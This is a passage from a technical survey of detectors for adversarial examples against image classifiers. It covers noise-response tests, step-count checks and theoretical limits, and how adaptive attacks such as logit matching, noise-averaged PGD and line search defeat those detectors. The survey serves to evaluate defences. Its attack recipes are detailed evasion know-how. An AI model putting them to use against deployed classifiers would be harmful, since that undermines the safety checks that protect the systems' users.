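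He and colleagues measured how far they could move from each new adversarial image, and from clean images, in many random directions before the label changed. In most directions, the boundary around the adversarial images was beyond the reach of the vote's noise, but it was still closer than for clean images. They then trained a small neural network to detect adversarial images from these distances and the neighbouring classes. It missed 7.2% of the new examples on MNIST and 5.3% on CIFAR-10, while flagging 9.6% and 8.4% of clean images. When they trained it only on C&W examples at $\kappa = 0$, it missed 74% and 57%, so a detector trained on shallow examples may fail on slightly deeper ones. The attack did not target this detector, and He and colleagues leave open whether a better attack could fool it.

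### Including the detector in the attack

An attacker can also add the detector's own measurement to the objective. Yu and colleagues did this with C1, their check on how much noise changes the class probabilities. Their attack minimises

$$L_1 + \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[\|h(x')-h(x'+\eta)\|_1\right],$$

where $L_1$ is the loss for giving the image the wrong label and the second term is the quantity C1 measures, averaged over noise.

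They ran the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images for up to 400 steps. After about 100 steps, the adversarial images' scores had fallen to the level of clean images, and they then dropped below it. The plotted ranges cover only the middle 40% of images, but no threshold can separate clean from adversarial images well when even these ranges overlap. The number of gradient steps needed to move the adversarial images into another class rose at the same time, which suggests that the attack defeated C1 by moving the images deeper into the wrong class.

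Roth and colleagues' noise-averaged attack on the log-odds test was less effective, leaving a detection rate of 71.4% on their best CIFAR-10 network. One difference is that their attack averaged only the classification loss and did not directly reward lowering the test statistic, whereas the attack on C1 did.

How the terms of an attack's objective are combined matters as much as which terms it includes. Carlini and Wagner found this when they attacked Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector, which caught 95% of ordinary C&W examples on CIFAR-10. Their first adaptive attack treated "adversarial" as an extra class, with a logit that rose with the measured variation, and the detector still caught 60%. They attributed this to the scale of the terms, because the variation came from the network's probabilities rather than its logits, and no single weight $c$ could balance it against the size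 of the change to the input.

They then dropped the combined objective. The later attack reduced the detection rate to about 2%. He and colleagues note that it kept the random draws fixed during optimisation, as their own attack does. If the evaluation had stopped after the first attempt, the defence would have appeared fairly strong.

### Attacking without knowing the type of noise

A noise-averaged attack can work with only an approximate guess at the detector's noise distribution. The attacker in Dziedzic and Krishnan's experiments knew only that the defence disturbs the image in some way. The attacker assumed one type of disturbance and made C&W examples that survived it. Dziedzic and Krishnan then tested these examples against defences that used other types. The table shows the accuracy that remained when the defence used Gaussian noise.

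| Disturbance the attacker assumed | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Removing high frequencies | 81.2% | 77.0% |
| Reducing the number of colours | 47.3% | 62.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 51.5% | 58.7% |
| Uniform noise | 30.2% | 58.5% |
| Laplace noise | 23.8% | 29.8% |

Laplace noise has more very small and very large values than Gaussian noise. Surprisingly, images made to survive Laplace noise weakened the Gaussian defence more than images made to survive Gaussian noise did.

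On CIFAR-10, noise strength probably explains this. Laplace noise reduced accuracy on clean images slightly more than uniform noise did, and uniform noise slightly more than Gaussian noise. An attacker who prepares for stronger noise has to move the image deeper into the wrong class, which also protects it against weaker noise. The explanation is less convincing for ImageNet, where the nominal level was 0.03 for Laplace noise and 0.04 for the other two.

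All these attacks were deliberately weak, with only one adaptive step, so accuracy was still 51.5% on images made against Gaussian noise and tested under the same noise. With unlimited steps, the attack on CIFAR-10 could reduce accuracy to zero.

An accuracy of 23.8% is a failure for a defence that tries to restore the correct label, but the noise test may still catch the images. Whenever a noisy copy gets the true label, its label has changed, so the average flip rate was at least 23.8%. If every image had exactly that flip rate, a test that flags an image when at least five of 20 noisy copies change label would catch just over half of them. To pass the test reliably, the attacker has to make the wrong label stable under noise, which the single-step attack did not do.

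### Attacking without access to the network

Moving inputs deeper into the wrong class also helps a black-box attacker, who has to craft adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope they transfer. When Carlini and Wagner tested a detector that uses the classifier's inner layers, 84% of low-confidence examples made against one copy of the detector also fooled another copy trained on different data. High-confidence examples raised this to 98% but needed a 28% larger change to the input. The decision boundaries of two networks trained for the same task differ slightly, so an example deeper in the wrong class is more likely to fool both. An attacker who raises the confidence setting only to improve transfer will therefore also make the examples more resistant to noise, perhaps without knowing that a noise test exists.

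Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine published defences, including the log-odds test, on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. In their adaptive attack, the attacker has some or all of the training images and replaces their labels with the defended system's labels. The attacker trains a substitute network on these labels to imitate both the classifier and its defence, then makes adversarial examples for the substitute with ordinary gradient attacks.

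Seven of the nine defences improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network, but this figure does not show how well the noise-based defences did. In principle, this attack avoids the main difficulty that noise creates for an attacker. If the defence takes a vote over noisy copies, the labels it returns already reflect the averaging, so the substitute can learn the averaged boundary from them, and its own gradients contain no noise.

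Attacks are harder when they use only the labels of submitted images and no substitute model. They typically find a misclassified image and then search along the line between it and the original for the point where the label changes. A randomised defence makes labels near that point vary from one query to the next. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) reports that its attack converged slightly more slowly and less stably against region voting than against ordinary networks.

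Dziedzic and Krishnan ran an older label-only attack on a network with random noise in its layers. Only about 20% of the misclassified starting images were still misclassified when the network classified them again. Repeating each query would reduce this inconsistency but make an already slow attack several times slower. The failure of such an attack is weak evidence of security, because the noise interferes with the search for adversarial examples but doesn't necessarily make them rarer.

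### When clean images are the less stable ones

If an attack moves an input deep enough into the wrong class, the adversarial image becomes more stable under noise than the clean one. In the earlier budget calculation, the clean image was 0.27 from a flat boundary, and the adversarial image could reach a depth of 1.12 on the other side. Noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ changes the clean image's label about 9% of the time and almost never changes the adversarial image's label, so a test that rejects unstable images would flag only the clean one.

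The 2024 paper on PASA, a detection method, reports a reversal of this kind, with clean inputs more sensitive to noise than adversarial ones. The attacks may have produced examples very deep in the wrong class, which is a simpler explanation than adversarial examples having some built-in resistance to noise.

Experiments that apply several attacks to the same network support the view that adversarial examples resist noise when they lie deep in the wrong class. On ImageNet, He and colleagues compared C&W examples at $\kappa = 0$ with examples from a one-step attack that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255. The one-step changes were on average about 59 times as long. The C&W examples lost their wrong labels under slight noise, and voting raised accuracy on them from 0% to 64%. The one-step examples were much more resistant, and accuracy on them was 22% with or without voting. The detector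 based on boundary distances was little better than guessing on these examples, with 39% false positives and 41% of attacks missed. If resistance to noise were a general property of adversarial examples, the C&W examples should have been resistant too.

Roth and colleagues' PGD examples were slightly deeper than clean images but still responded more to noise. For adversarial images to respond less than clean ones, they probably have to be deep enough to outweigh the effect of the region's shape. The result can also depend on what is measured. A fixed-budget attack often makes the network extremely confident, so a detector that compares probabilities could rate an adversarial image as very stable even though noise moves its logits a long way.

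An experiment could separate these explanations by starting with minimum-distance examples, raising the confidence setting gradually, and recording the flip rate and the changes in both logits and probabilities. If depth is the cause, the adversarial images should start out less stable than clean ones and become more stable as the setting rises. Yu and colleagues' attack on C1 produced such a crossover. Because the attack rewarded stability directly, it shows that an attacker can cause the reversal, but not how often ordinary attacks do so by accident.

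Because of this reversal, a detector needs both an upper and a lower threshold on the response to noise. With only the upper threshold, it will miss adversarial examples very deep in the wrong class, and with only the lower one, it will miss those just over the boundary.

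## Checking for inputs that are too deep, and attacks that match both measures

An attacker can beat C1, Yu and colleagues' noise check, by moving an image deep into the wrong class, but that leaves the image unusually far from any boundary. Random noise rarely changes a clean image's label, yet a search that follows the gradient finds a wrong label close by. Yu and colleagues expected attackers to struggle to reproduce both properties, so they added a check that rejects inputs that are too hard to attack.

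### Counting the steps to another label

The added check, C2, runs PGD on the input and counts the steps until the label changes. A count above a threshold means the input is suspiciously deep. C2t directs the search towards a randomly chosen class, while C2u stops at any change of label. The full detector rejects an input that exceeds the threshold for C1, C2t or C2u.

The attack that defeated C1 did change C2t. After 400 steps of that attack, the middle 40% of C2t step counts for adversarial images hardly overlapped with the middle 40% for clean images.

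*Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses almost the same measurement but rejects inputs that are too easy to attack, rather than too hard. Zhao, Yang and colleagues estimated the smallest change that would alter each image's label. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.385 for clean images, 0.033 for examples from an iterative attack and 0.0005 for C&W examples. A lower limit on the step count catches adversarial examples just past the boundary. Yu and colleagues already catch those with C1, and use an upper limit to catch examples far beyond the boundary.

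The step count is only a rough measure of distance, because it also depends on the classifier's confidence. Tramèr and colleagues found that the released code's version of PGD omits the sign function from the usual update, which Yu and colleagues told them was intentional. The sign function makes each step move every pixel value by the same amount. Without it, step length depends on the size of the gradient, which can be close to 1 when the classifier is unsure and 0.00001 or less when it is confident.

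This affects C2u most. An untargeted search follows the gradient of the loss for the predicted class, and that gradient is tiny when the classifier is confident. With two classes and a logit lead of 10, the search begins with steps roughly 10,000 times shorter than at the boundary. A targeted search avoids this because the loss for a class with almost no probability has a large gradient. On ImageNet, Yu and colleagues gave C2u a step size 40 times C2t's and allowed it 1,000 steps instead of 200. On CIFAR-10, C2u detected none of their attacks, because clean images also needed very many steps.

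### The 49% result

To test the full detector, Yu and colleagues designed an attack whose objective sums four terms. The first rewards the wrong label, and the second rewards stability under noise, to pass C1. The third rewards images that a single gradient step would move into a randomly chosen class, to pass C2t. The fourth rewards images that would lose their label after one step away from the predicted class, to pass C2u.

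The table gives detection rates for a ResNet-101 on ImageNet at a false positive rate of 20%. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, which often distorts an image visibly. "C&W" again means the C&W loss within this limit.

| Loss and step size of the attack | C1 alone | C2t alone | Full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| PGD, 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
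| PGD, 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |
| C&W, 0.01 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 68.8% |
| C&W, 0.03 | 10.3% | 80.0% | 71.8% |
| C&W, 0.1 | 6.8% | 88.2% | 80.9% |

With small steps, the attack left many images sensitive to noise, and C1 did better than C2t. Larger steps made the images stable, and C2t did better. The full detector sometimes catches fewer attacks than its best single check, presumably because the three checks share the 20% allowance for false alarms.

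The lowest figure in the last column, 49%, is the worst case that Yu and colleagues report at a false positive rate of 20%. At a rate of 10%, the worst case was 26.4%. The corresponding figures on CIFAR-10 were 37.4% and 18.7%. The 49% was a large improvement on feature squeezing, which detected almost nothing on ImageNet when they attacked it in a similar way. The detector is still weak, because flagging one input in five at random would catch 20% of attacks. In the earlier stream of 10,000 inputs with 100 adversarial examples, only about one in 41 of the detector's alarms would be genuine.

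Yu and colleagues describe their criteria as "mutually exclusive", meaning that an attacker who improves one makes the other worse. As evidence, they plot the terms of the attack's objective. The term for C1 returned to its low starting value, while the term for C2t stayed high. Their attack did not satisfy both checks at once, but another attack might.

The flat-boundary model gives a reason to doubt the claim that the criteria conflict. In that model, an adversarial image exactly as deep as a clean one matches it on both flip rate and distance from the boundary. The criteria conflict only if the boundary curves around adversarial images so much that they must be abnormally deep to withstand noise.

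### The double check inside the log-odds test

The log-odds test has no separate check for depth, but Tramèr and colleagues showed that its statistic already contains one. Leaving aside the standardisation, the average gain of class $i$ on the predicted class $y$ is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[Z(x+\eta)_i - Z(x+\eta)_y\right]}_{\text{noise term}} + \underbrace{\left[Z(x)_y - Z(x)_i\right]}_{\text{confidence term}}.$$

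The noise term is high when noise often moves the image into class $i$. The confidence term is the predicted class's lead before noise is added, so it is high when the classifier is very confident. An image passes only if the sum of the two terms is low, and increasing the classifier's confidence in the wrong label raises the confidence term.

The invented logits below continue the earlier example, where the classifier labels an image "dog" and the test compares that label with "cat". With the mean, spread and threshold used there, the test flags any gain of 1.35 or more.

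| Image labelled "dog" | Confidence term | Noise term | Gain of "cat" | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog | 5.0 | −4.1 | 0.9 | no |
| Cat altered by C&W at $\kappa = 0$ | 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | yes |
| Cat altered by PGD | 25.0 | −17.0 | 8.0 | yes |
| Cat altered by noise-averaged PGD | 25.0 | −20.5 | 4.5 | yes |

The C&W example has almost no lead, so the confidence term doesn't flag it. But it lies so close to the boundary that noise makes "cat" the leading class, which the noise term detects. The PGD example keeps the label "dog" under noise, but its lead falls from 25 to 17, a much larger drop than for any image of a real dog.

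Noise-averaged PGD makes the wrong label more stable without making it less confident. In the table, noise removes 18% of the lead from both this example and the clean dog, so they are equally stable in relative terms. But the example's lead falls by 4.5, from 25, while the clean dog's falls by only 0.9, from 5. The averaged loss keeps falling as the wrong class's lead grows, so it doesn't discourage a large lead. This is why the detection rate was still 71.4% against Roth and colleagues' adaptive attack.

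### Copying the logits of clean images

If excess confidence exposes the attack, the attacker can aim for ordinary confidence instead. Tramèr and colleagues chose a clean image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise

$$\|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

the squared distance between the logits of the adversarial image and those of the clean one. When the two match, the adversarial image has the wrong label and exactly as large a lead as a real member of that class.

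They tested this logit-matching attack on Roth and colleagues' released CIFAR-10 detector, with the same limit of 8/255. The attack always fooled the classifier. The test detected 17% of the attacked images with one source of Gaussian noise and 10% with ten. The extra sources probably lowered the detection rate because each one adds another way for a clean image to cause a false alarm, so the defender has to make every comparison more lenient.

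Because the attack did not yet account for the noise term, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the matching objective over noise, so that the logits of the noisy copies also had to resemble those of the clean image. Detection fell to 0%, below the false positive rate. Roth and colleagues had also averaged over noise, but they used a loss that rewards confidence.

Hosseini and colleagues had published a similar attack in 2019. Their logit mimicry attack copies class averages instead of a single image. For each class, the attacker calculates the average logits of clean images, $h_t$, and the average logits of their noisy copies, $h'_t$. The attack then minimises

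$$0.25\,\|Z(x')-h_t\|_2 + 0.75\,\mathbb{E}_\eta\|Z(x'+\eta)-h'_t\|_2.$$

Because $h'_t$ comes from noisy images, noise should shift the adversarial image's logits about as much as it shifts those of a typical clean image. The adversarial image would then also get past a detector with a lower threshold, which rejects images whose logits shift too little.

The table compares this attack with a noise-averaged C&W attack on Hosseini and colleagues' ResNet-56. Both attacks had a limit of 8/255, and the false positive rate was 5%. The learned detector is their small network that takes the clean and noisy logits as input.

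| Noise level $\sigma$ | Log-odds test, noise-averaged C&W | Log-odds test, mimicry | Learned detector, noise-averaged C&W | Learned detector, mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 51.8% | 0.9% | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.05 | 48.8% | 2.2% | 93.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 88.2% | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.1% |

The log-odds test caught the largest share of noise-averaged examples at $\sigma = 5$. This fits the split into two terms, because the statistic mostly measures confidence when the noise is that strong. The mimicry attack also controls confidence, and neither detector caught more than 2.2% of its examples at any noise level.

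Hosseini and colleagues then plotted the region around the new examples. They did not find the adversarial cone that Roth and colleagues had found around PGD examples, and no amount of noise made the true class the most probable on average. The cone is therefore produced by particular attacks and is not a property of all adversarial examples.

### Retraining the detector

One response is to train the learned detector on mimicry examples. When Hosseini and colleagues did this with $\sigma = 0.05$, the detector caught 62.7% of them at a false positive rate of 5%. One likely reason is that the attack gives every example in a class nearly the same, average-looking logits, whereas the logits of real images vary, so the detector can easily learn the pattern.

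The attacker can respond by adding the detector's loss to the objective. This loss is low when the detector classifies the image as clean, and the attacker can compute its gradient with respect to the pixels. The new attack still fooled the classifier every time, and the retrained detector caught 1.7% of the attack's examples.

Hosseini and colleagues next repeated the exchange 25 times. In each round, they attacked the current detector to make 1,000 new adversarial examples, then trained it on these and 1,000 clean images. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original mimicry examples. It caught only 2.9% of new examples made to evade it, a lower rate than the one at which it flagged clean images.

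Retraining achieved so little partly because the attacker controls 3,072 pixel values, while the detector reads only 20 numbers. Even with those 20 numbers fixed, the attacker can still change the image along thousands of dimensions. Each round of training rules out some combinations of the 20 numbers, but the detector has to keep accepting those that clean images produce, and the attacker can aim for them.

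Hosseini and colleagues conclude that an attacker can always find new examples that fool the network and evade any detector of this kind, but their experiment covers one classifier, one small detector and 25 rounds, so it doesn't establish "always". *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) treats training such a detector as a minimax game, in which the attacker changes the image to raise the detector's loss and the defender changes the detector to lower it. Some adversarial images may have the same 20 numbers as a clean image, and even the best possible detector of this type couldn't tell them apart.

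### Searching along a line

Yu and colleagues' detector is harder to attack with a single objective, because a step count has no useful gradient. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the four-term attack had failed for reasons other than the strength of the defence. Only the term for the wrong label had an adjustable weight, and they expected that term to dominate the other three.

*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) calls this weakness of summed objectives "perturbation waste". An attack may use up its limited perturbation on fooling the detector far more thoroughly than necessary while the classifier still gives the correct label, or the reverse. The right balance between the terms may also change during the attack, so no fixed weight works throughout.

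Their remedy is to work on one goal at a time. Each step targets the classifier if the image lacks the wrong label the attacker wants, and the detector if it has that label. A refined version removes from every step the part that would undo progress on the other goal. Against four other published detectors, these attacks reduced each protected classifier's accuracy to 0%, with no detections. One detector's original evaluation had reported a 2% success rate for attackers, and the new attack reached 100% within the same limit.

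Tramèr and colleagues used an even simpler attack on Yu and colleagues' detector. They ran 100 steps of PGD, this time using the sign of the gradient, to make a very confident adversarial image. This image passed C1 but was too deep to pass C2. They then searched the straight line between it and the original image for a point that passed both.

Testing 1,000 points along the line often worked, but it took several minutes per image, because the detector runs PGD on every point. It also missed some usable stretches that were too short. A binary search solved both problems. If a point withstands noise but is too deep, the search moves back towards the original image, and if noise changes the prediction too much, it moves towards the confident adversarial image. If a point fails both checks, the attack starts again with a new adversarial image. (The published rule appears to have its two updates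 the wrong way round, so these directions follow its stated purpose.)

The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and was never detected on either. Both results were within the limits Yu and colleagues set.

A simplified detector shows why such points can exist. Suppose it uses $\sigma = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10 images, accepts flip rates up to 10%, and rejects anything more than 0.5 from the boundary. If the boundary is flat, every point between 0.13 and 0.5 past it is accepted. If the boundary wraps around the image with a radius of 50, noise has the same effect as moving the point 0.31 closer to the boundary, so only points between 0.44 and 0.5 past it are accepted. With a radius of 40, no points are accepted.

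If the criteria excluded each other, as Yu and colleagues claim, this window would always be closed. On CIFAR-10, their noise level of 0.01 left it wide open, since an image only 0.013 past a flat boundary has a flip rate of 10%. The claim was more plausible on ImageNet. A 224×224 photograph has about 150,000 values, and noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ would close the window in this example at any radius below about 2,000. The attack nevertheless found a point that met both criteria for more than 99% of images.

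Yu and colleagues also compared their detector with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.03, it detected 84.0% of examples from their strongest PGD attack, whereas an adversarially trained network classified 45.8% correctly. They measured the 84.0% using their four-term attack, so it is weak evidence of how the detector would do against a better attack.

### What a secure detector would imply

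*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) provides a way to assess such claims without designing an attack. It proves that a detector secure against changes of up to $\varepsilon$ can be used to build a classifier secure against changes of up to $\varepsilon/2$. Here, a detector is secure for an image if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the limit.

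The construction takes an image that an attacker has moved by at most $\varepsilon/2$. If the detector accepts the altered image, the construction uses its label. Otherwise, it searches all points within $\varepsilon/2$ of the altered image for one that the detector accepts, and uses that point's label. The search always succeeds, because the original image is one such point. Any point it finds is at most $\varepsilon$ from the original, and the detector never accepts a wrong label within that distance.

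Nobody can carry out this search exactly on a large neural network, so the theorem does not produce a practical classifier, but it helps test whether a detector's results are plausible. Research suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. A detector is therefore suspicious if its results imply a much better classifier than anyone has built. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the results of 12 implied such a classifier.

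Roth and colleagues' results imply a classifier with at least 66% accuracy against changes of 4/255, which is below the 79% that the best existing classifier reached. But logit matching reduced their test's detection rate to zero, so a claim can pass this comparison and still be wrong.

Tramèr's list also includes a 2019 ImageNet detector that is almost certainly Yu and colleagues'. Although its detection rate was 49%, its results guarantee only 7% accuracy once you subtract false alarms, missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary mistakes, compared with 5% for an adversarially trained classifier at half the distance.

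The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is secure up to $\varepsilon/2$, a detector that rejects every input with a differently labelled point within $\varepsilon/2$ is secure up to $\varepsilon$. The midpoint between an original image and an altered image at distance $\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon/2$ from both. The classifier labels this midpoint correctly, so if it mislabels the altered image, the two labels differ and the detector rejects the altered image.

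This detector rejects inputs for being too close to a boundary, the opposite of C2. The noise test is a crude version of it, because it samples random points near the input instead of finding the worst one. Even the ideal version rejects every clean image that is close to a boundary, so its accuracy on clean images can be as low as the classifier's accuracy under attack.

### Later detectors

Recent detectors mostly measure something other than the response to noise, but attacks that match what they measure are still a problem. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) uses a principle similar to Yu and colleagues' to combine two scores calculated from the network's layers. Each score was generally weakest against attacks aimed directly at it, which supports using both but leaves open whether one attack can satisfy both at once.

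*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested detectors that measure how unusual an input's internal features are. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate of every detector it tried fell to 0% when the attacker included the detector in the objective. An attack on one detector also defeated another that used the same features. The changes had an $L_2$ length of about 12, roughly seven times the longest change possible within 8/255, so the result does not show that small changes are enough.

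*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports detection rates of 84–90% on three datasets of small images under attacks designed against its method. The attacker knows the detector's design but not the secret string of bits it uses. This attacker is weaker than those who defeated the log-odds test and C2, because those noise tests keep only the individual noise draws secret, and an attacker can average over them.

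*Learning to Verify* (2026) argues that detection can be as difficult as robust classification when the attacker knows everything. It recommends attacking each detector directly, checking that the changes stay within the stated limit, and reporting how often the attack succeeds. Otherwise, a low attack success rate may be mistaken for evidence of a strong detector.

### Classifiers trained to resist attacks

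The attacks on the log-odds test and on Yu and colleagues' detector all faced classifiers with ordinary training, and most had a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues expect their logit-matching attack to work poorly on an adversarially trained classifier, because earlier research found it hard to give one image the logits of another in such a network. They leave open how well the log-odds test would perform with an adversarially trained classifier, and whether an attack that targets the confidence term more directly would defeat the combination.

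Tramèr's theorem can be used to estimate how much a detector could add. The best classifier in that paper had 79% accuracy against changes of 4/255, so an ideal detector built on it would be secure against changes of 8/255 on 79% of images. A noise test samples only a few random points near the input, so it would probably be secure on fewer images.

Zhao and colleagues report a much better result for their own combination, which adds their step-count detector and a detector for large changes to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, 72% of attacks succeeded against adversarial training alone, and 0% succeeded against the combination. However, the researchers designed the attacks themselves, and each attack had to evade several defences at once. Attacks that optimise a sum of objectives tend to fail in that situation, so the 0% could reflect weak attacks.

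Other combinations have turned out worse than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that randomly drops pixels and reconstructs the image. Combined with adversarial training, it had 32% accuracy under their attack, while the same network with adversarial training alone had over 40%. They suspect that the attack used in training was too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one. Their attack on another defence that used adversarial training reduced its accuracy from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

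Adversarially trained detectors resisted attacks better than the noise tests, which failed completely. One defence in the same collection trains a separate detector for each class on adversarial examples and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. At a false positive rate of 5%, a better attack lowered its accuracy from 55% to 37%, and Tramèr and colleagues thought it unlikely that further attacks would reduce it much more. The remaining accuracy was below that of an ordinary adversarially trained classifier.

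## What noise during training changes

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool, but it is expensive because every training step includes an attack on the network. With a seven-step attack, it takes about eight times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training. Noise augmentation adds random noise to the training images instead and needs no extra gradient calculations. It also trains the network for what the noise test measures, a label that survives noise. One round works like this:

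1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Add fresh Gaussian noise to each image, either at a fixed $\sigma$ or at one drawn at random between zero and an upper limit.
3. Run the network on the noisy images and calculate the loss against the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss. The next time an image comes up, it gets different noise.

After training, the network usually runs on images without added noise, so its answers and gradients are as repeatable as those of an ordinary network. This repeatability matters when judging how robust the network is.

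### Why small noise acts as a penalty

Noise augmentation minimises the loss averaged over noise. For small noise, the expansion used earlier for the classifier's output also works for the loss $L$, as *Invariant backpropagation* (2015) notes, and again only the Hessian term survives the averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[L(x+\eta)\right] \approx L(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(x).$$

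The trace of $H$ is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what this means for the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (f_k(x)-t_k)^2$. Here $f_k$ is the network's output for class $k$, and the target $t_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The term that noise adds is

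$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\sum_k\left[\|\nabla f_k(x)\|^2 + (f_k(x)-t_k)\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2 f_k(x)\right].$$

(Bishop's published version has an extra factor of one half on the right-hand part, which does not affect his conclusion.)

The left-hand part is the squared rate at which the output changes as the image changes. The right-hand part is awkward because it can be negative. Bishop shows that it drops out at the solution. With enough data, a flexible network trained on squared error learns to output the average target for each input, and small noise shifts that solution only by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. Averaged over the targets, $f_k - t_k$ is therefore of order $\sigma^2$, which makes the whole right-hand part of order $\sigma^4$. Training with small noise is then equivalent to training without noise and adding the penalty

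$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\sum_k\|\nabla f_k(x)\|^2.$$

With squared error, this penalty tends to push the boundary away from the training images. The targets require the output for the true class to be close to 1 at a training image and close to 0 at images of other classes. An output that can change only slowly needs a longer distance to fall from near 1 to near 0.

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which sets no such limit on the outputs. For a single output with probability $p$ and logit $a$, Bishop's penalty becomes

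$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\frac{\|\nabla p\|^2}{p(1-p)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla a\|^2.$$

Because $p(1-p)$ is tiny wherever the network is confident, the penalty nearly vanishes there. A network can therefore reduce the penalty by becoming more confident, without moving the boundary. For example, doubling every logit quadruples $\|\nabla a\|^2$, but where the logit was 10 it also reduces $p(1-p)$ by a factor of about 22,000, so the penalty there falls more than 5,000-fold.

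### What changes when the noise is large

These formulas assume that the noise is small compared with the distance over which the slope of the network's output changes. On a CIFAR-10 image, even noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ crosses many of the linear regions of a ReLU network. With noise that large, the noisy copies that end up on the wrong side of the boundary matter most, and the loss on those copies rises with the network's confidence.

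For a very confident network with a flat boundary, the average loss under noise falls as the image gets deeper inside the intended class, just as it does in a noise-averaged attack. In training, reducing this loss moves the boundary away from the training image. Training therefore does little to push the boundary more than two or three standard deviations of the noise from the image.

For $\sigma = 0.05$, that puts the boundary 0.10 to 0.15 away. It was already about that far away in Cao and Gong's ordinary CIFAR-10 network, so training with noise this weak would change little. Even $\sigma = 0.4$ would push the boundary out to only about 0.8 to 1.2, still within the 1.74 that an attacker can reach with a limit of 8/255.

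Training also acts directly only on the training images, so a network can be much less stable around new ones. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise at $\sigma = 0.15$ and tested it at the same noise level. It classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

### Accuracy in noise and what it costs

Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with several amounts of noise, drawing $\sigma$ at random up to a limit for each image.

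| Upper limit of $\sigma$ in training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy in the training noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no noise) | 75.9% | – |
| 0.1 | 75.5% | 73.9% |
| 0.2 | 75.2% | 70.9% |
| 0.4 | 74.2% | 65.2% |
| 0.6 | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| 0.8 | 72.4% | 54.0% |

Clean accuracy falls by a modest 1.7 percentage points for a limit of 0.4. On CIFAR-10, accuracy suffers at much lower noise levels, probably because the images have so few pixels that noise soon hides the object. When Ford and colleagues trained and tested networks with the same noise, accuracy was 94.8% at $\sigma = 0.025$, 90.4% at 0.075 and 62.2% at 0.25.

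They also tested their networks on a benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption, each at five strengths. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10. The overall column leaves out Gaussian noise, since some of the networks had trained on it. (Shot noise is the random variation in a camera's count of incoming light.)

| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | JPEG compression | Fog | Low contrast |
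|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 77.2% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% |
| Noise, $\sigma$ up to 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 90.0% | 71.5% | 58.9% |
| Noise, $\sigma$ up to 0.4 | 74.7% | 84.6% | 82.9% | 51.8% | 41.5% |

Training with moderate noise and adversarial training perform almost equally well overall. Noise training is better against noise and compression, while adversarial training is better against blur. Over the five kinds of blur, adversarial training averages 81.8%, compared with 76.5% for training with noise up to 0.1 and 74.6% for ordinary training.

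Adversarial training and training with noise both make networks much less accurate on images with fog or low contrast. At the largest reduction in contrast, accuracy was 85.7% with ordinary training, 55.3% with adversarial training and 19.4% with noise training up to 0.1. This is probably because a network trained to ignore small differences between pixels can't recognize the object once fog or low contrast has made all the differences small. Too much noise in training can outweigh the benefit, and the network trained with noise up to 0.4 did worse overall than the ordinary one.

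The stability can also depend on whether the noisy images have been compressed. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network trained with noise up to 0.4 on the benchmark's strongest Gaussian noise. It was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% accurate on the benchmark's published files, which contain the same kind of noise but are saved as JPEGs. People can hardly see the difference. A defender who trains on uncompressed noise and then receives compressed photographs from noisy cameras could therefore get far less stability than they would expect from the training results.

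Ford and colleagues found that noise training moderately improved robustness to adversarial attacks, and that adversarial training improved it more. Noise training did more to raise the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, and adversarial training did more to increase the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. This fits what each method trains on, since random noise rarely points towards the nearest error, while PGD searches for it.

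### Gaussian augmentation as a defence

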